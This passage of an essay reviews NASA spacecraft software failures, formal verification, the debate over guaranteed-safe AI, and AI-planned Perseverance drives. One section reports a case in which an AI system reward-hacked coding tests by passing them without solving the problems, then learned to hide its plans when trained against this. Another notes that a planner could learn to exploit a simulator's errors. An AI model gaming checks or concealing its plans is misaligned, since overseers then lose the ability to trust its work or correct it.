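The spacecraft could not have survived below about 80 kilometers. It either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through and went back into orbit around the Sun.

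This loss is a poor example of a single attempt, because the team could still command the spacecraft until it arrived. People had noticed discrepancies in the tracking data since the spring but reported them only informally. One way of calculating the path consistently put it closer to Mars than the others did, and nobody resolved the difference. The team did not carry out an optional fifth course correction. The board also blamed thin staffing, inadequate training and the navigators' unfamiliarity with the spacecraft. JPL's director, Edward Stone, regretted the laboratory's "inability to recognize and correct this simple error" in *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, published by JPL.

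Verification should have caught the fault, since a correct specification existed. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) attributes the loss to a process that never confirmed the navigation software met its requirements. Engineers could have run the program on a thruster firing of known size and checked the output against the specification.

The code-checking tools that JPL later used on Curiosity would probably not have helped. An ordinary static analyzer treats 10 pound-seconds and 10 newton-seconds as the same number, and the fault did not involve timing. Programmers can label quantities with their units so that a tool rejects a mismatch, but the labels would have had to stay with the data when it passed from one organization's program to another's. The faulty program ran on the ground, so even a perfect check of the flight software would have missed it.

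### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander was due to land ten weeks later, on 3 December 1999. In the meantime JPL added navigators, who found that estimates of small thruster firings were less accurate than the team had assumed. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a special review board, shows that this work succeeded. The lander apparently entered the atmosphere at an angle of 13.10 degrees, well within the permitted range of 13.25 ± 0.94. The project had learned from the Orbiter's navigation failure in time, but it still lost the lander, probably to an unrelated fault.

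The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can be sure what happened. In SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board's findings include "compelling evidence" that the engines shut down too early, but also six other plausible causes. The likeliest sequence is this:

1. High above the ground, the lander unfolds its legs. The movement makes a sensor in one of them briefly signal a touchdown.
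2. The signal lasts for two consecutive readings, so the software accepts it and stores it.
3. At an altitude of 40 meters, the software starts acting on touchdown signals. It finds the stored one and shuts down the engines.
4. The lander, already descending at about 13 meters per second, falls the rest of the way. Martian gravity adds 3.7 meters per second every second, so it hits the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 22 meters per second. The planned speed was about 2.5.

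Engineers knew that the sensors produced false signals. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's reported that the flight software was required to ignore them but the requirement was not specific enough. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) found that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for a check that such signals would do no harm. The two accounts are compatible if the requirement to ignore the signals was set for the lander as a whole but never reached the programmers in a usable form.

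A test of the whole lander could still have exposed the problem, but the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly during that test. The team fixed the wiring but did not repeat the full test of the legs unfolding. JPL's board also noted that the lab's sensor design had no electrical filter to remove brief signals.

Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) reported that one more line of code would have prevented the premature shutdown. Controllers could still reach the lander late in the flight, since the plan that JPL's board described included a final course correction about six hours before it entered the atmosphere. This fits Yudkowsky's view of repair channels, because controllers could not use a working link to fix a fault that nobody had found.

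The code would probably have passed a check against its written requirements, because the crucial requirement was missing. A model checker could have found the sequence above if someone had included false sensor signals in the model and set it to look for an engine shutdown above the ground. Both steps depend on the knowledge that never reached the programmers. The Lander's software failed validation because its specification left out something the mission needed, whereas the Orbiter's failed verification because it broke its specification.

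### Where dangerous errors come from

Faults like the Lander's were already familiar. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz of JPL examined 387 software errors found during integration and testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Those that could have endangered a spacecraft arose mostly because the documented requirements differed from what the system needed or because people misunderstood how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft. Few of the 387 were coding mistakes confined to a single module, presumably because earlier tests had removed most of those.

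Lutz studied errors that testers caught, so her results are also evidence that careful testing finds many faults in requirements. Six years later, nobody caught the Lander's false signal or the Orbiter's unit error, which fell into the same two categories.

In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004), Nancy Leveson of MIT examined both 1999 Mars losses, failures of European and American rockets, and the temporary loss of a solar observatory. The technical details differed, but she found similar underlying weaknesses, including complacency about software, unclear responsibility, poor communication, missing specifications and unrealistic tests. Because she studied only a handful of accidents and did not compare them with successful missions, her study cannot show how much each weakness raises the risk. It does suggest that better code analysis alone would leave much of the problem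 unsolved.

### Using AI to find gaps in requirements

*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) argues for better tools and cites the Polar Lander report as its evidence that errors in requirements can cause catastrophes when they surface only in operation. Its authors work at NASA's Ames Research Center and want to use AI models to check systems that themselves contain AI.

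One of their two proposed tools, SemaLens, would monitor what a vision system sees. In their example, a rover must follow a path until it reaches a traffic cone. A model trained on images and text scores how well each camera image matches a description such as "cone", and any score above 0.4 counts as a match. Ordinary logic then checks whether the rover has met its requirement. This step is exact, but it can give the wrong result if the scores are inaccurate.

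The other tool, REACT, addresses a problem closer to the Lander's. A language model lists the possible meanings of a requirement written in plain English. The tool shows engineers example situations in which those meanings lead to different behavior, and they choose the meaning they intended. REACT then translates that meaning into formal logic, checks for conflicts with other requirements, and generates tests.

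If a requirement for the Lander had read, "Do not use touchdown signals above 40 meters," engineers could have interpreted it in two ways. The software could store a signal from higher up and act on it at 40 meters, or it had to discard the signal. An example showing the engines cutting out at 40 meters would have made the difference obvious. Mavridou and colleagues present REACT with a worked example rather than a trial on a real mission, so nobody yet knows how reliably it would produce examples that reveal such ambiguities. REACT also starts from written requirements, so without one about the touchdown signals, it would have had nothing to translate.

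## The view that the methods do not reach learned behavior

People who doubt that JPL's methods carry over to modern AI argue that nobody knows how to write requirements for most of what a learned system does. The requirement missing from Mars Polar Lander, by contrast, could have been written in one line once someone thought of it. A model checker needs a property to check and a model of the system small enough to search. Neither is available for the behavior that matters most in a learned system, such as recognizing a hazard or giving harmless advice.

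### Four obstacles to formal methods

Chien described four similar obstacles in hand-written space software: specification, representation, tractability and expertise. Learning worsens some of them much more than others.

A formal check usually needs precise descriptions of the thing to be checked, how it runs, and the condition it must satisfy. For a planner, these might be its model of the spacecraft, the algorithm that turns the model into plans, and a definition of a sound plan. Chien points out that writing the last two descriptions takes enormous effort, and that a mistake in either undermines the result.

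A neural network's weights, the numbers set by training, describe it completely, and it runs by ordinary arithmetic. But there is no condition to check it against, because nobody can define a hazard in terms of pixels.

Training also makes a flawed condition more dangerous, because it pushes a system toward whatever earns a high score, including loopholes. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities drawn up around a conference of more than 100 participants, describes an AI system that exploited weaknesses in how its programming work was scored by writing solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it not to plan such exploits, it learned to hide its plans instead.

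Chien's second obstacle, representation, is that space software has to deal with geometry, continuous quantities and several time scales at once, which formal tools handle badly. The arithmetic inside a learned network is easy to represent, but the relation between an image and the rocks in front of the camera is not.

Proofs about learned behavior are far less tractable. They often require an exhaustive search, and the number of cases tends to grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A color image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million values, each between 0 and 255, so there are 256^1,800,000 possible images, a number with more than 4 million digits. The largest SPIN run on the Remote Agent covered about 200,000 states. Researchers can sometimes avoid checking every input by calculating bounds on a network's output, but this works best on small networks.

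The last obstacle is expertise, since world-class specialists did the model checking on Curiosity and few projects can hire people like that. AI is more likely to remove this obstacle than any of the others.

Chien still thinks formal methods may be the best chance of making autonomous systems reliable, because he expects testing and expert review to become unmanageable as those systems grow more complex.

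### The same code with different weights

A neural network's code could satisfy all ten of Holzmann's coding rules while its behavior remained completely unconstrained. A tiny invented network is enough to see why. It steers a rover using two numbers, the amount of rock on the left (L) and on the right (R), and computes

turn = a × L + b × R,

where a positive result means a turn to the right. If training sets a = 1 and b = −1, rock on the left makes the rover turn right, away from the rock. If training sets a = −1 and b = 1, the rover turns into it. The program is identical in both cases. It can check its inputs and claim no new memory, and a tool can prove that it always finishes.

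A large network mostly repeats this kind of arithmetic in loops of fixed length, so the code that runs it can follow the rules too. A reviewer might spot a wrong sign among two weights, but not among billions. The rules are still worth applying, because a memory fault in the code could crash the rover whatever the weights are.

### The case against promising proofs

Andrew Dickson made the broader objection in August 2024, with JPL as one of his examples. He says JPL used a formal tool called PropCheck to guarantee that internal bugs would not make Perseverance's landing software fail. That probably overstates what any such tool can show, but his point is that the guarantee covered the program and not whether the landing would succeed. He cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software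 would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, so a proof about events in the world is only as reliable as the model of the world it uses. For the threats people worry about most, he thinks no adequate model is likely soon. Proving that a DNA sequence could not harm anyone would, in his view, require measuring the starting state of whole human bodies in enough detail and then simulating them for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A proof about a machine also does not show that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, so people would have to keep inspecting it.

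Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a popular tool for testing programs on random inputs, reached a similar conclusion in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Speaking for himself, he said he likes formal verification but thinks many papers promise too much. Even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for the tools. Proofs are easier if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, but then they no longer apply to the real system. Adding a model of the world doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to show that the added model is accurate. He would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong.

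### The program they were criticizing

Both critics had in mind Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper proposes that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, built from three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification says which effects are acceptable.
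- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

Dalrymple and colleagues admit that specifications get harder to write as AI systems work in more open-ended settings. If a chatbot must never give harmful advice, for instance, someone has to define harm, and whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the person who follows it.

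One answer is to specify the whole system instead of the learned part. Engineers may be unable to define what counts as correctly recognizing a pedestrian, but they can require a car to keep a minimum distance from everything around it. The rover's developers could likewise require that its wheels never hit a rock above a certain height, without mentioning pixels. This is an improvement because it replaces a vague requirement with a precise one. But to prove that the rover meets it, they would still need a model of how the terrain, camera and network interact.

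The paper also shows how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If a verifier proves that a system is safe for n steps, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then the system is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, an ε of one in a million gives a guarantee of 99.9%, while an ε of one in a thousand gives only 37%. The proof is the same in both cases, and somebody has to estimate ε by other means. This supports Hatfield-Dodds's complaint. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

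Some of the disagreement comes from the two sides discussing different proposals. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both ridiculed the idea of a DNA synthesizer that proves its products safe for people. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, answered that he had meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. Engineers can specify that without simulating cells. However, the paper also suggests limiting how harmful the molecules found by automated medical research can be, and that would require knowledge of biology that the critics say nobody has.

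### What cheap proofs change

Omohundro's main reply to Dickson was that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce. Engineers can also design systems to be easy to verify, rather than having to verify whatever they are given. He proposed that an untrusted AI should submit each design or action with a proof that it meets a specification. A simple, trusted program, which he calls a gatekeeper, would check the proof and block anything that failed. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking.

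He was right about proofs. In August 2024 he relayed predictions that AI would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Some came with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, so people could trust them without understanding them, which is how Omohundro's gatekeeper is supposed to work.

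The proofs were also cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost of a typical result at very roughly $100 to $1,000 and reports that 42% of the results had complete Lean certificates. In November, Anthropic models proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). After that, it is hard to argue that proofs about software will remain too laborious for anyone but specialists.

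All these results began with what Aaronson calls "crisply-stated problems". One of the October results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. Its proof runs to 199 pages, but its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a definition already in Lean's standard mathematical library. No library contains a definition of a hazard to a rover, or of harm to a person. Even in mathematics, a formal statement can differ from the problem it is meant to express, and the checker would still accept a valid proof of it. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

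Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps most with Chien's problems of expertise and tractability, and only where someone can say exactly what to prove. AI may also help with specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it criticize a proposed specification or find cases where two versions differ, much as the REACT tool does for written requirements. People would still have to decide which version they meant.

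A commenter on Dickson's argument explained that a program can carry a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions, but that it is harder to specify that the program must never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of innocent-looking requests. Engineers would have to describe every system the program might ever contact, including faults that nobody has found.

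When another commenter asked whether he could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro said he was focused on protecting infrastructure, such as software, cryptography and hardware, from attack by AI. He later agreed with Hatfield-Dodds that directly verifying the weights of large language models was unlikely to be practical. This narrows the disagreement. Engineers can prove things about the software around a network, but neither side has a way to prove that a large network has learned the right behavior.

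*The Singapore Consensus* takes much the same view. It supports work on proofs about AI-written code and about measures to contain AI, but concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, were on its planning committee, so hostility to the idea does not explain the conclusion. The report was published in 2025, before the recent proofs, but those proofs do not supply the missing specifications.

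### A learned classifier on Earth Observing-1

JPL has used learned components without proving that they had learned the right thing. Instead, it limited what their mistakes could do.

The Autonomous Sciencecraft software on the Earth Observing-1 satellite analyzed images on board and selected what to photograph next. For example, it could take more pictures of a volcano after detecting an eruption. Part of the analysis used a support vector machine, a fairly simple learned classifier, to sort pixels into snow, water, ice, land and cloud. The classifier was trained on scenes that an expert had labeled by hand.

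The classifier never commanded the spacecraft. Its results could lead only to a request for a new observation, which went to a planner. The planner passed its activities to an executive, which turned them into commands for the ordinary flight software. As Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005) explain in *Safe Agents in Space*, each layer checked what it received from the one above. Experts on the satellite's various systems listed ways the software could damage it, more than 80 in all, and the team added every safeguard that took reasonable effort. Two of the hazards show how the layers overlapped:

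| Layer | An instrument stays on and overheats | An instrument is exposed to the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Check that a turn-off command follows soon enough | Check which way the satellite faces while the covers are open |
| Planner | Schedules turning on and off together, within the limit | Plans turns only for times when the covers are closed |
| Executive | Turns the instrument off if it runs too long | Blocks turns while the covers are open |
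| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite into a safe mode |

The limit for the satellite's main spectral imager was 19 minutes. A rule like this works the same way whether the request comes from a person, a hand-written program or a learned one, so the team could check the rule without knowing anything about the classifier.

None of the layers checked whether the classifier was right. If it mistook cloud for snow, the satellite might waste an observation or miss something interesting. In *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (2004), Cichy, Chien and colleagues write that they had little time for testing and spent it mainly on the satellite's safety, because they could tolerate a missed image but not a damaged spacecraft.

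Layers of checks are not always independent. The team generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's constraints, which kept the two consistent but also copied any mistakes. In the example that Cichy and colleagues printed, the comments say that an instrument's cover must be open for calibration, but the planner's constraint and the generated check both require it to be closed. If the constraint is wrong, comparing it with the check would not reveal the mistake. The flight software's own protection was separate, but Tran and colleagues call it "not foolproof" and tried never to depend on it.

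JPL planned the software as a six-month demonstration but used it until 2017. That is good evidence that a learned component can work safely inside hand-written limits. However, the classifier had very little authority, and the worst it could normally do was request the wrong picture.

### The drives that Claude planned

Claude had a more consequential job in December 2025, when it planned two drives for the Perseverance rover. A bad route can end a mission. Spirit, an earlier rover, got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out.

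Engineers gave Claude information from years of rover driving, images from orbit and slope data. Claude identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, joined ten-meter segments into a route, and critiqued and revised its work. It then wrote the commands in the rover's planning language. Perseverance drove 210 meters on 8 December and 246 meters two days later, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

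Engineers used the rover's digital twin to check more than 500,000 telemetry variables, including the rover's projected positions. They also reviewed the routes and made changes, which Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes as minor. In one narrow corridor, the drivers divided the route more finely. They could improve the plan there because they had photographs from the ground, which Claude had not seen, that showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly.

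Perseverance also had its own navigation software to steer around obstacles between waypoints, so the drives tested a combination of Claude, a simulator, human reviewers and the rover's software. They are good evidence that the combination can work, but nobody verified Claude itself. Two successes are also weak evidence of how often Claude would produce a bad route, since a planner that failed half the time would still succeed twice in a row one time in four.

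### When checking the output is enough

JPL could use Claude's routes safely without understanding its weights, because engineers could check each finished route, as testers had checked the Remote Agent's plans. Whether this approach works elsewhere depends on the task, the simulator and the time available.

A rover route is a short list of positions and commands, and engineers know how a bad one can fail: the rover tips over, hits something or gets stuck. An AI agent working on the open internet has no comparable list of failures, as the database example illustrates. An AI's task can also grow beyond its original limits. Hatfield-Dodds points out that someone can turn an AI that only gives advice into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and automatically carrying out its answers.

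The simulator has to be accurate about whatever could go wrong. JPL uses this one every day, so engineers can compare its predictions with what the rover does. No one has an equally well-tested simulator of how people will respond to advice, or of what a new molecule will do in the body. A planner trained to pass a simulator's checks could also learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of the same problem in specifications, where a measure that works well in ordinary use can fail once a powerful system optimizes for it.

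Finally, the methods require people to have time to review the work. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that Claude could halve the time spent planning routes, and JPL hopes that AI will support drives of a kilometer or more with less work for operators. If Claude writes routes faster than people can review them, the engineers will have to rely more on the simulator, which might lack details that a driver would notice in a photograph. A rover can stand still while people on Earth decide, but a lander's checks have to run on board, using limits that someone wrote before it arrived.
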